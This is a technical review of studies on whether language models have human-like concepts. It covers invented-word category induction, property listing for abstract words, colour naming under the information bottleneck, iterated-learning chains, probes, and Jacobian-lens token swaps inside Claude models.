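If the model assigns "chubbles bragely" a probability of 0.02 after "ruper" and each control 0.005, the advantage is ln 4, or about 1.4. A value above zero means that the model extends the bisder's property to its relative more readily than it extends properties from further away. (The researchers also averaged over several sentence frames.)

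The models favoured the close relative. This advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from training, so it came from the categories, not the invented words. A clustering program also recovered the full tree from the internal states of the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model.

This is probably the clearest evidence that a language model can use a category beyond its name, since the category here had no name. But this may not require a discrete category. Things that share properties come to have similar states in the model, and a new fact could spread from one to another through this similarity alone, much as Malt and colleagues suggest for people. The models also lost the ability once the facts stopped appearing in training, and larger models trained on the same amount of data showed less of it. Sobotka and colleagues suspect that larger models rely less on the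 categories because they can memorise each fact separately.

### Listing properties and rating them

Concepts such as justice lack the visible features that birds and tools have. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models on abstract words with two experiments that psychologists had already run on people. Some of the models, including Gemini and Qwen3-VL, had also learned from images.

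In the first experiment, each model listed four things that came to mind for each of 293 nouns. The prompt gave the example of *sympathy*, with the properties *hug*, *friends*, *joy* and *sun*. *Hug* is something the senses can perceive, *friends* is a social situation, *joy* is an emotion or other internal state, and *sun* is a verbal association. The researchers had a language model sort all the answers into these four types and calculated how often each type occurred for each noun. They then correlated the models' frequencies with people's.

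Models gave many more verbal associations than people did, and far fewer emotions and internal states. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, had an average correlation of 0.37 with people, whereas two panels of people would correlate at about 0.97. In the second experiment, which used 236 abstract words and five clues per word, the best model's correlation with people was 0.36, compared with 0.91 between people. Models agreed with one another much more than with people, and larger models were no better.

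Some of the gap comes from how the comparison was made. The human figures are averages over whole panels, and one person listing four properties would fall well below them. The people in the first experiment had also responded to German words, while the models saw English translations. Neither difference seems large enough to explain the gap, especially as the second experiment did not use translations. On concrete words the best model reached only 0.53, also far below people, which makes Chlapanis and colleagues' claim that the gap is specific to abstract concepts less convincing.

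The same models did much better at rating 751 nouns from 1 to 7 on statements such as "I relate this word with human emotion", which covered 14 dimensions from colour to morality. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average correlation with human ratings, at 0.76. The paper gives the human ceiling as about 0.89 in one place and 0.78 in another, so the best models were either somewhat below people or almost level with them.

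### Missing concepts or habits of production?

The ratings suggest that models encode which words involve emotion but don't output this information unless prompted. When researchers artificially strengthened an internal feature linked to social content in a small Gemma model, the model's share of social properties rose by about 15 percentage points, which fits this explanation.

Parikh's results show that a model's first answer reveals little about what it knows. A model that says "oak" eight times out of eight can also describe a larch. In the training pipelines he could examine stage by stage, models moved most towards these stock answers when developers trained them on example conversations. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) likewise found that models mostly gave word associations that were common among people. The assistants in the property experiments may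 have similarly learned to answer like a reference book. Running the same prompts on models trained only to predict the next token would help test this.

But the rating task also helps a model by naming the dimension. "Grief" and "emotion" occur together in many texts, so a model could rate "grief" high on emotion through verbal association alone. Habit also can't explain every weakness, because some models did badly even when asked about a dimension directly. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings of whether words relate to bodily movement correlated with people's at only 0.12.

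Training on images doesn't seem to solve the problem. The text-only Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters did better than the Qwen3-VL models of the same sizes in both listing experiments and in the ratings, although the models may also differ in other ways.

Habits of production probably explain much of the shortage of emotion, but some models may really lack knowledge of bodily movement. Models do not always favour association, however. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) gives examples of similarity judgments in which people matched *cat* with *meow* while models chose *rat*. The examples are few, but they suggest that a model's reliance on association depends on the task.

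### Consistency across tasks

If the category that a model seems to have changes with the question, it is doubtful that one stable concept lies behind the answers. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested this with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. They used three tasks: listing and checking features, choosing which of two words is closer in meaning to a third, and rating pairs from 1 to 7. They turned the results of each task into a map of the 30 items and calculated how much of the variation in distances on one map the other could account for:

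| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| features and choices among three words | 96% | 72% |
| features and ratings of pairs | 84% | under 50% |
| choices among three words and ratings of pairs | 72% | under 50% |

The human feature lists came from Dutch speakers in Belgium and the other human data from Americans, so people agreed across languages as well as tasks. Suresh and colleagues concluded that people have a common conceptual core that models may lack. The test was fairly coarse, because two maps that both separate tools from reptiles will already largely agree. Comparing distances only among tools or only among reptiles would be more informative.

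GPT-3 is now several generations old. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) still cites the finding, but no one seems to have repeated the three-task comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. The nearest evidence is in the scores Chlapanis and colleagues published. Gemma 3 27B came eighth of 21 in the rating task and last in the first listing experiment. Across all 21 models, the two rankings correlate at about −0.1, so a model's rank in one task barely predicts its rank in the other.

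Agreement between tasks matters more than a high score on one of them, because a general-purpose concept has to work in several tasks, while a model can do well on any single task by a method that works only there. One such method is remembering published human data. Suppose a model has memorised people's average ratings for a fraction $f$ of the words and gives unrelated numbers, with the same mean and spread, for the rest. Its correlation with people will then be about $f$. Memorising three-quarters of the ratings would therefore give a correlation of about 0.75, almost the best score in the rating task. Nobody has shown that any model did this, but we can't rule it out from the score alone.

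Low agreement between tasks can also have a dull explanation. If a model's answers vary from run to run, two tasks will disagree even if the same knowledge lies behind both. Researchers can correct for this by repeating each task and dividing the correlation between tasks $A$ and $B$ by their reliabilities:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{AB}}{\sqrt{r_{AA}\, r_{BB}}}$$

If the tasks correlate at 0.6 and have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, the corrected value is 0.6/√0.72, or about 0.71.

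A better test would teach a model about invented things, as Sobotka and colleagues did, and then have it sort them, pick the odd one out and extend new properties from one to another. If the categories had names, even perfect agreement across these tasks could come from the model relying on the same word in each.

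## Colour naming and the trade between simplicity and accuracy

Colours are as useful for testing a model's categories as they were for testing people's. Researchers have recorded how speakers of more than a hundred languages name the same colours, so they can check whether a model divides colours as English does and whether it divides them well by a standard that favours no particular language.

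### What makes a set of colour words efficient

The standard comes from *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (2018), in which Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues argue that languages balance simplicity against accuracy. A few broad colour words are easy to use but leave the listener unsure which colour is meant, while many narrow ones are more informative but take the speaker more effort. The information bottleneck, a principle from information theory, provides a way to calculate this balance.

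Perception is noisy, so a speaker who sees a colour has in mind a range of colours it might be, each with a probability. Call this her meaning, $m$. She chooses a word $w$ with probability $q(w \mid m)$. The complexity of the naming system is the information that words carry about speakers' meanings:

$$I(M;W) = \sum_{m,w} p(m)\,q(w \mid m)\log_2\frac{q(w \mid m)}{q(w)}$$

Here $p(m)$ is how often speakers need to express each meaning, and $q(w)$ is how often they use each word. The accuracy of the system is the information that words carry about the colour itself, $u$:

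$$I(W;U) = \sum_{w,u} q(w)\,p(u \mid w)\log_2\frac{p(u \mid w)}{p(u)}$$

Both are in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. An efficient system makes the following quantity as small as possible, where $\beta$ sets how much accuracy is worth compared with simplicity:

$$F_\beta = I(M;W) - \beta\, I(W;U)$$

An invented world has four equally common colours: red, orange, green and blue. A speaker who sees red is 75% sure it is red but thinks it may be orange. She confuses orange with red in the same way, and green and blue with each other.

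One language in this world has two words, *warm* and *cool*. Speakers use each half the time, so the complexity is 1 bit. A listener starts with four equally likely colours, or 2 bits of uncertainty. Hearing *warm* leaves two equally likely colours, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the accuracy is also 1 bit.

Another language keeps *warm* but replaces *cool* with *green* and *blue*. Its complexity is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. After hearing *green*, a listener is 75% sure that the colour is green, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty. The average uncertainty is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.81 = 0.91 bits, so the accuracy is 2 − 0.91 = 1.09 bits.

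| Words | Complexity | Accuracy | $F$ at $\beta = 2$ | $F$ at $\beta = 6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *warm*, *cool* | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −5.00 |
| *warm*, *green*, *blue* | 1.50 | 1.09 | −0.69 | −5.07 |
| one word for red and green, one for orange and blue | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.62 | −0.13 |

The third word adds half a bit of complexity and less than a tenth of a bit of accuracy, so it is worth having only if $\beta$ is above about 5.3. If speakers were 99% sure of what they saw, that threshold would fall to about 1.09. The language in the last row is as simple as the first, but it puts very different colours under the same word, so it does worse than *warm* and *cool* at any positive $\beta$.

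### How close real languages come

Zaslavsky and colleagues applied this to the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 colour chips, and to similar data for English. They placed the chips in CIELAB, a colour space in which the distance between nearby colours roughly matches how different they look. For each value of $\beta$, they used a program to search for the best naming system.

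The languages came close to this limit, with values of $\beta$ only slightly above 1. To check that the limit wasn't easy to approach, the researchers made 39 altered versions of each language's system by shifting its categories around the range of hues. The real system was more efficient than all 39 in 93% of the languages, and more efficient than most of them in the rest.

As $\beta$ rises, the best systems gain categories in roughly the order that Berlin and Kay proposed. The main exception is yellow, which the theory predicts very early, whereas languages with few colour words usually have words for black, white and red. The theory also depends on how often speakers need to talk about each colour, which the researchers estimated from naming data. When they assumed that speakers need to talk about all colours equally often, the predicted systems resembled the real ones noticeably less.

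Efficiency doesn't guarantee resemblance to human languages either. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural Evolution via Iterated Learning and Communication Explains Efficient Color Naming Systems*, generated hundreds of artificial systems using random colours as category centres. By their threshold, 38% of these systems were unlike every language in the survey, yet those systems tended to be more efficient than the real languages. Researchers therefore need to measure how efficiently a model names colours separately from how closely its categories match human ones.

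### English colour names in 39 models

Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, measured both. They tested 39 models, from GPT-2 to Google's Gemini 2.0, on the 330 chips. Each prompt gave a colour as three numbers between 0 and 1, for the amounts of red, green and blue in sRGB, the usual colour code on computers. The model had to choose one of 14 English words, such as *red* or *maroon*. For models that accept images, they also ran a version with a coloured square in place of the numbers.

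Efficiency loss measures how far a model's system falls short of the best possible one, at the value of $\beta$ that suits it best. Alignment compares two systems directly. If $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the names that two systems give to the same colour, and $H$ is the uncertainty about a name before anyone knows the colour, then

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{I(W_1;W_2)}{\max\{H(W_1),\,H(W_2)\}}$$

Two systems that divide colours identically score 1 even if they use different words, and unrelated systems score 0. The two-word and three-word languages above would score 1/1.5, or about 0.67.

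Gemini 2.0 and the instruction-trained version of Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters came close to English colour categories. Many smaller models and many trained only to predict text produced no coherent categories. Size and instruction training generally helped, but even Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, fell well short of English. A few models' categories looked more like those of Mayoruna, a language in the survey with fewer colour words than English.

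A low score doesn't necessarily mean a model knows little about colour. Imel and Zaslavsky found that telling a model the numbers were RGB values could improve its answers, so some models may not have recognised the code. They also gave the four best models the same colours as CIELAB values, and all four did worse. If the models had only been grouping similar numbers, CIELAB should have helped, because distances in CIELAB match human vision better than distances in RGB. These models' knowledge of colour therefore seems to depend on RGB, a code that is common in online text.

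The two most successful models had also been trained on images, so their results can't show what a model learns from text alone. Showing the larger models the colours as squares didn't improve their alignment with English, though, and sometimes reduced it.

### Passing invented words down a chain

A model could do well on English colour names by remembering which names go with which codes. Imel and Zaslavsky therefore used invented words, such as "tovo" and "feglu", in a second study, which adapted an experiment that Jing Xu, Mike Dowman and Thomas Griffiths ran with people in 2013. In that experiment, one person learned random pairings of colours and invented words, then named all 330 chips. The next person learned from a sample of these answers, and so on for 13 generations. The random systems gradually came to resemble real colour vocabularies.

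In the version for models, each generation is a new prompt with six examples for every word in the vocabulary, so 12 for two words and 84 for fourteen. Each example pairs an invented word with three sRGB numbers, described only as "features", and no prompt mentions colour. The model then labels all 330 chips, with access to its ten most recent answers. A random sample of its labels becomes the examples for the next generation.

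Each generation sees only a few examples and has to guess the rest, so any tendency in its guesses builds up along the chain. If all the learners are ideal Bayesian reasoners with the same expectations, the final systems reflect only those expectations. Language models probably don't meet this condition exactly, but the method can still reveal strong tendencies.

The researchers ran chains with Gemini 2.0, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B. All four moved towards efficient systems, usually within about four generations. Gemma, Llama and Qwen drifted to simple systems, near the lower end of the range of complexity found in human languages. Only Gemini kept systems across most of that range. Its final vocabularies resembled real languages of similar complexity and were more efficient on average than those in the human experiment.

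Imel and Zaslavsky suggest that Gemini was better at learning from many examples in a prompt. They tested whether each model could reproduce the labels it had just seen. With two to six words, all four models were right about 80% of the time or more, but with fourteen, only Gemini sometimes reached that level. A model that can't retain its examples will tend to merge words, leaving fewer distinctions for the next generation to learn from. Training on images can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma was trained on them too.

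The drift towards simple systems also doesn't show that the other three models prefer simple categories whenever they use words. The small neural networks that Carlsson and colleagues trained drifted the same way when each generation only learned from the last, and about 6% of those chains ended with a single word for all colours. When each generation also had to communicate colours to a listener, the systems stayed within the range of human ones. The chains of language models had no listener, so nothing penalised a vague vocabulary.

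### Do invented words rule out copying?

Invented words rule out the simplest kind of copying, because no training text links "feglu" to particular colours and the first examples in each chain were random. Gemini also can't have reproduced English colour naming as a whole when it had only four or five words.

But Gemini could have recognised the numbers as colours and used what it already knew about those colours. If the examples of "feglu" were mostly greens and blues, it could extend the word to everything English calls *green* or *blue*. Merging English categories like this would produce a system close to those of many real languages with fewer colour words. Imel and Zaslavsky used only sRGB in the chains because the models had done badly with CIELAB, so the chains give no evidence about colours given in an unfamiliar code.

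Another experiment with Gemini makes this more plausible. Imel and Zaslavsky replaced the colours with 64 circles that varied in size and in the angle of a line inside them. When Gemini was given each circle as a pair of numbers, it struggled. When it was given pictures instead, its chains produced compact, orderly categories. The researchers think Gemini struggled with the numbers because probably no text online connects them with what the circles look like, whereas the web is full of colour codes.

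Simply grouping similar colours could also explain part of the result. For comparison, the researchers ran fourteen-word chains with a program that gives each chip the label of the nearest example in sRGB. The program's systems were closer to human languages than those of the leading open models, but not as close as Gemini's. So only Gemini's results clearly need an explanation beyond a tendency to give neighbouring colours the same word.

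Researchers could test whether knowledge of familiar colour codes explains Gemini's human-like systems by replacing the three numbers with unfamiliar mixtures of them that keep similar colours close together. If the systems stayed just as human-like, that knowledge probably wouldn't be the explanation.

Still, if Gemini did use its knowledge of colour, that would be evidence that it has colour concepts, because it would have applied a grouping it already had to new words without a prompt that mentioned colour. This would weaken only the stronger conclusion that the model has a general bias towards efficient categories.

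### Do models compress categories more than people do?

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary nouns and concluded that models compress categories more efficiently than people do but lose some of the categories' meaning. They used 1,049 items from 1970s psychology experiments, in 34 categories such as birds and furniture, and tested more than 40 models whose internal states could be inspected.

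The researchers found each model's categories using k-means, which sorts items into a fixed number of clusters so that each item is close to its cluster's average. They compared these clusters with the human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Contextual states from each model's best layer scored about 0.55. The paper reports an average of about 0.45 for token embeddings, but none of its detailed scores for them is above 0.29 and most are below 0.10. The contextual states are therefore the better evidence that models recover human categories.

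Shani and colleagues also correlated closeness in the models with human ratings of typicality. The correlations were below 0.2 for most models that generate text, but reached 0.35 to 0.44 for Word2Vec, an older method like FastText. It isn't entirely clear what they compared, because the main text describes the closeness of "robin" to "bird", while the captions describe the closeness of each item to the centre of a cluster. Many items also consisted of two or more tokens, and averaging their embeddings could easily lose the meaning of the whole word. That loss probably isn't the only reason for the low correlations, since Shani and colleagues found no link between tokenization and their results, and the contextual states they tested did no better.

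For compression, they scored each way of grouping the items by

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta\,\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c}\sum_{i \in c}\lVert e_i - \bar{e}_c\rVert^2$$

The first term is the amount of information an item's cluster gives about which item it is. For eight items in two clusters of four, that is 1 bit. The second term is the average squared distance between each item's position $e_i$ and the centre of its cluster, $\bar{e}_c$. Lower scores are better. With $\beta$ set to 1, the models' clusters always scored better than the human categories.

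The method largely guarantees that result. The formula requires a numerical position for every item. People's category judgments don't supply these, so the positions used to score the human categories have to come from a model. K-means chooses its clusters to keep the distances between those same positions small within each cluster, so it would score better than almost any grouping that people had made for other reasons, however efficient that grouping was for their purposes.

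For the same reason, the study doesn't contradict the finding that human colour vocabularies are nearly optimal. The colour research measures accuracy by how much a listener can learn about a colour, in a space based on human vision. Shani and colleagues' measure involves no listener and no standard outside the model.

No one seems to have published a direct reply to the compression result. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) follows up the typicality result. It uses sparse autoencoders to test whether the overlap between items' active features matches human typicality rankings better than the states themselves do. A better match would mean that the models already had knowledge of typicality, in a form that simple distances don't capture.

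### Colour similarity in text

Language models encode some information about which colours look alike, even without colour codes. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and others found that language models' states for colour words partly matched the colours' positions in CIELAB, a colour space that places similar-looking colours close together.

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of colours, musical pitches, tastes and other sensations. The ratings correlated with people's in all six domains. A map of the colour ratings recovered the colour wheel, in which purple connects blue back to red. GPT-4 also reproduced differences between English and Russian colour naming.

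This is good evidence that models have learned which colours people find similar. It is weaker evidence about whether they use this information when a question isn't about colour.

### Colour metaphors

People also use colour words figuratively, as in "green with envy". *Statistical or Embodied?* compared how adults with typical colour vision, colour-blind adults, painters, and ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 handle such language. Each group chose colours for abstract and invented words, and interpreted familiar and unfamiliar metaphors.

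The colour-blind and colour-seeing adults chose very similar colours. According to Stanford University (2025), the two groups agreed more with each other than with GPT-3.5. The model linked "math" with blue more strongly than people did, and Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that it overwhelmingly chose green for the invented word "gricker". USC Chan adds that the model failed more often than people did on new metaphors, such as a meeting that "made him burgundy", and when it had to give the opposite of a colour association. It also referred less often to bodily experience when explaining its answers.

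The researchers see this as a sign that even limited sensory experience matters. But people share much more than colour vision, including emotions and everyday life, and any of these could explain why they agree. The model's strong tendency to give a single answer may also be common to chatbots in general, like the stock answers Parikh found.

GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and is several generations old, so its failures are weak evidence about what current models can do. Repeating the study with today's leading models would not isolate the effect of better language learning, because most of them were also trained on images. A recent text-only model would make a better comparison.

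### What people blind from birth know about colour

Most colour-blind people see many colours. People blind from birth are closer to a text-only model in this respect, because they learn about colour almost entirely from what others say. (They do have their other senses, and they talk with people who can answer questions.)

In 2021 Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and others found that blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. Yet both groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. They expected two bananas or two stop signs to be the same colour, but not two cars, and they gave similar explanations. They also made similar inferences about invented objects. The blind participants therefore understood why things have the colours they do, even when they didn't know what colour a particular thing was.

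A language model could easily have the reverse profile, having memorised many colour facts from text without understanding what they depend on. Asking the same questions about invented objects would test for that understanding. A researcher could describe a new fruit and a new kind of suitcase, then ask which is more likely to be the same colour every time.

In 2007 Andrew Connolly, Lila Gleitman and Sharon Thompson-Schill asked people to pick the odd one out among three fruits or vegetables. Colour influenced the choices of sighted people but not those of people blind from birth, even the ones who knew the colours well. LLaMA3-70B also did worst on colour-based choices in a separate odd-one-out test, although the descriptions it read may have left colour out. Adding colours to the descriptions would show whether colour influences the model's choices, as it did for the sighted participants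 but not the blind ones.

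## Probes and interventions on words inside the model

A language model's internal states may contain information that plays no part in its answers, just as some of the blind participants knew the colours of fruit without using them to pick the odd one out. Probes can find such information, but only interventions can show whether the model uses it.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to tell the tight fits of *kkita* from loose ones. She writes 2,000 descriptions of events, half of each kind, without using the verb or "tight". She runs the model on each description and saves the contextual state $h$ of the last token at one of the middle layers. The probe has a weight for each number in $h$, and it turns the state into a probability:

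$$P(\text{tight} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

A program adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on 1,600 of the descriptions until the probabilities fit the true labels as well as possible. The model itself stays unchanged. The researcher then tests the probe on the other 400 descriptions. If it classifies 368 correctly, its accuracy is 92%. The weights also define a direction in the space of possible states, and moving a state along $w$ raises the probability that the probe assigns to "tight".

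The probe may have reached 92% just by learning which nouns go with which label, since rings and pen tops mostly appear in tight fits and apples in loose ones. It could do this even if the model had no category of tight fits.

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this, called a control task. Here the researcher would toss a coin for each noun, label every description according to its main noun, and train a new probe of the same kind on these random labels. Knowing about tight fits can't help with this task, so any success comes from memorising nouns. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

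$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

Two probes might score as follows:

| Probe | Real task | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 92% | 61% | 31 points |
| small neural network | 95% | 90% | 5 points |

The neural network is more accurate, but it could have done nearly as well by memorising, so the linear probe is better evidence that the model's states distinguish the two kinds of fit.

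High selectivity still doesn't show that the model uses the distinction, so researchers also intervene. They can remove a direction $v$ of length 1 by subtracting the part of the state that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

If a model fails after a representation is removed, the failure is ambiguous, as it would be after suppressing *kkita*, because the removal may have damaged the model more generally. Swapping one representation for another is more informative, because damage can make an answer wrong in many ways and is unlikely to produce the particular wrong answer that the researcher predicted.

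### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a long series of such swaps in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduce a method called the Jacobian lens, which gives every token in a model's vocabulary its own direction at each layer. They mostly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, which accepts images and was further trained as an assistant, so their results can't show what a model learns from text alone. They found the same kind of structure in a version from before the assistant training.

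Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the state at layer $\ell$ for the token at position $t$, and let $h_{\text{final},t'}$ be the final state at the same position or a later one. If a researcher adds a small change $\delta$ to the earlier state, the final state changes by approximately

$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

The fraction stands for a Jacobian, a matrix that gives the effect of each number in the earlier state on each number in the final one. These effects depend on the context, so the researchers averaged them over positions and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text:

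$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The model computes the score of each token $k$ by multiplying the final state by a fixed list of weights, $u_k$. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the average effect of the change on that score is

$$\Delta z_k \approx u_k \cdot (J_\ell\,\delta) = (J_\ell^{\top} u_k) \cdot \delta$$

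The direction for token $k$ at layer $\ell$ is therefore $v_{k,\ell} = J_\ell^{\top} u_k$. On average, a small step in this direction raises the token's score more than a step of the same length in any other direction.

Averaging removes effects that are specific to one context. Suppose a state had only two numbers, and in one context raising the first by 1 raised the score for "spider" by 2, while raising the second by 1 raised it by 3. If we write these effects as (2, 3), and three other contexts gave (2, −3), (3, 1) and (1, −1), the average would be (2, 0). The second number affects the score in each context, but its effects cancel out in the average, so it contributes nothing to the direction for "spider".

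To read a state, researchers apply the average matrix and then the model's usual last steps, where $W_U$ contains the weights for all tokens:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The result is a ranked list of tokens. An older method, the logit lens, omits $J_\ell$. It gives similar lists in the last layers, but in earlier layers it often gives meaningless fragments.

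To swap two tokens, researchers put their directions side by side in a matrix $V$ and calculate how much of each the state contains, $c = V^{+}h$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. They then exchange the two amounts:

$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

Here $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$. A state with 5 units of *spider* and 1 of *ant* ends up with 1 of *spider* and 5 of *ant*, and the rest of the state stays the same.

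When the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it, *Soccer* appeared in the readout just before the answer. After they replaced it with *Rugby*, Claude answered "Rugby". This result follows partly from the method's definition, since it looks for directions that affect the model's output. It is more surprising that the model also uses these directions in reasoning it doesn't write down.

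### Unspoken steps in reasoning

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal, although the word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer. The lens showed *spider* in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped it for *ant*, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swapping the unstated step produced the predicted new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

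The direction for *spider* might already contain some of the direction for *8*, in which case the swap could have changed the answer without any reasoning. But swaps of the unspoken step had to take place about 17% of the network's depth earlier than swaps of the answer, so the model seems to use the animal to work out the number. When Opus 4.5 had to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 likewise reached the top of the readout in that order.

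Another experiment compared the lens with a probe. For each unspoken step, such as *China*, the researchers averaged the states from prompts that implied it in different ways and subtracted the average for all the steps. They divided the resulting direction into a part they could build from 25 token directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the variance. They then swapped each part separately in 90 questions:

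| What the researchers swapped | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| the token directions themselves | 60% |
| the part of the probe built from token directions | 61% |
| the remainder of the probe | 28% |
| the remainder, with the relevant token directions held fixed | 6% |

The probe correctly detected information about China in the state, but most of what it detected had little effect on the answer. Selectivity can't show whether the information a probe detects affects the answer.

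The readout can contain words in a different language from the task. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model answered with the Chinese word for "big", while the lens showed English *big* and *bigger*. Swapping those for *long* and *longer* changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". The direction for *big* therefore seems to represent a meaning that the model can express in either language, and the English word is a convenient label for it.

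### Using one representation for different questions

The researchers tested whether one direction serves several tasks by making the same swap in questions that required different facts. Replacing *France* with *China* changed the model's answer from Paris to Beijing for the capital, from French to Chinese for the language and from Europe to Asia for the continent. The answers therefore all depended on the same direction.

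Other concepts gave weaker results. The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question for each and 192 swaps in all. The predicted answer ranked first in 76 swaps (40%), and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps succeeded, but none of the number-word swaps did. Month swaps succeeded some of the time and animal swaps rarely.

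Swaps tended to fail when the state had contained little of the original token's direction. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or it may use number concepts that don't line up with the directions for words such as "four". The evidence for reuse is therefore strong for countries and patchy for everything else. (Countries may be an unusually easy case, because many of them have one standard name and a fixed list of facts attached to it.)

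### Using a category without its word

The model can also use information without using the word for it. In one experiment, it read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced *Spanish* with *French* inside the model while it processed the question. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

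*Spanish* appeared in the readout about equally often whether or not the swap changed the answer. So a lens readout has the same weakness as a probe, because a word can appear in it without affecting what the model does. The result for continuing the passage is less conclusive than it looks, because the researchers changed only the states for the question. The model could still have drawn on its unchanged states for the Spanish text.

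A similar experiment avoids this problem. Claude can continue a text whose lines are roughly equal in length and break its own lines in about the right place, which requires some record of how many characters a line has. No numbers appeared in the readout during this task, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties at every position left the line breaks unchanged. When Claude was asked for the length of a line, number words appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When it was asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S. The model apparently uses the number word when it has to report the length or do something new with it.

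The direction for a word and a probe for its category can also respond differently. The researchers showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. The direction for *python* became much stronger, but a probe for Python code hardly changed once they had removed its word-linked part. Real Python code moved the same probe strongly. In a test of verb tense, a past-tense sentence moved the probe by six standard deviations while *past* stayed far down the readout. Claude can therefore represent the past-tense category without activating the word *past*.

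### What survives when the words are suppressed

The researchers also suppressed word-linked content in general, a rough counterpart to verbal interference in people. At each position, they removed the ten strongest token directions across a range of layers, except those for the ten most likely next tokens, so that the model could still produce its immediate output.

Accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell to near zero under the heaviest suppression. Sonnet 4.5 also did much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 on analogies, summaries, translation and writing sonnets. But it could still judge sentiment and grammar, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before. Accuracy on school mathematics problems dropped much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the written text held the intermediate results.

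The model could also still answer odd-one-out questions, which psychologists use to study concepts apart from names. This suggests that the model can compare things without its strongest word-linked content. However, the researchers removed whichever ten directions were strongest, so the result doesn't show that the model would keep a particular category after losing that category's name.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that without these directions Claude loses its "higher-order cognitive functions" but keeps others, such as recalling simple facts. However, scores also fell sharply on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. Many of the tasks the model could still do let it choose from given options or copy from a passage, while many of those it could no longer do required it to produce its own words. The researchers protected only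 the likely next tokens, so suppression could have removed words the model would need a little later. Testing the same analogies as both multiple-choice and open questions would show how much of the loss comes from having to produce an answer.

A smaller experiment separated naming a concept from other uses of it. The model read about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then had to name either the country described or a different one. Removing the direction linked to the word *France* from the early part of the relevant layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to answer "France" when it was supposed to name another country. The direction therefore did more than prepare the model to say the word.

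### How good a lexical test is it?

The lens is a lexical test because it starts from words to look for a model's concepts. It is a better test than asking the model to name something, since the word need not appear in the question or the answer. The swaps are good evidence that the model uses word-linked representations in inference, at least for familiar content such as countries and common animals.

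These results can't show that all of a model's concepts correspond to words, because the method only has directions for tokens in the vocabulary and so labels everything it finds with a token. The researchers give the example of *photosynthesis*, which appears only as the fragment *phot*. As with token embeddings, a category without a word has no entry of its own.

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long develop this objection in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of replies that Anthropic invited. The vocabulary may contain separate tokens for "dog", "DOG" and French "chien", although the model may need only one concept for all of them. The model may also have a concept of a sheepdog, or of a dog as the one doing something, without a token for it. The lens could therefore closely approximate some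 of the representations the model reasons with and miss others entirely.

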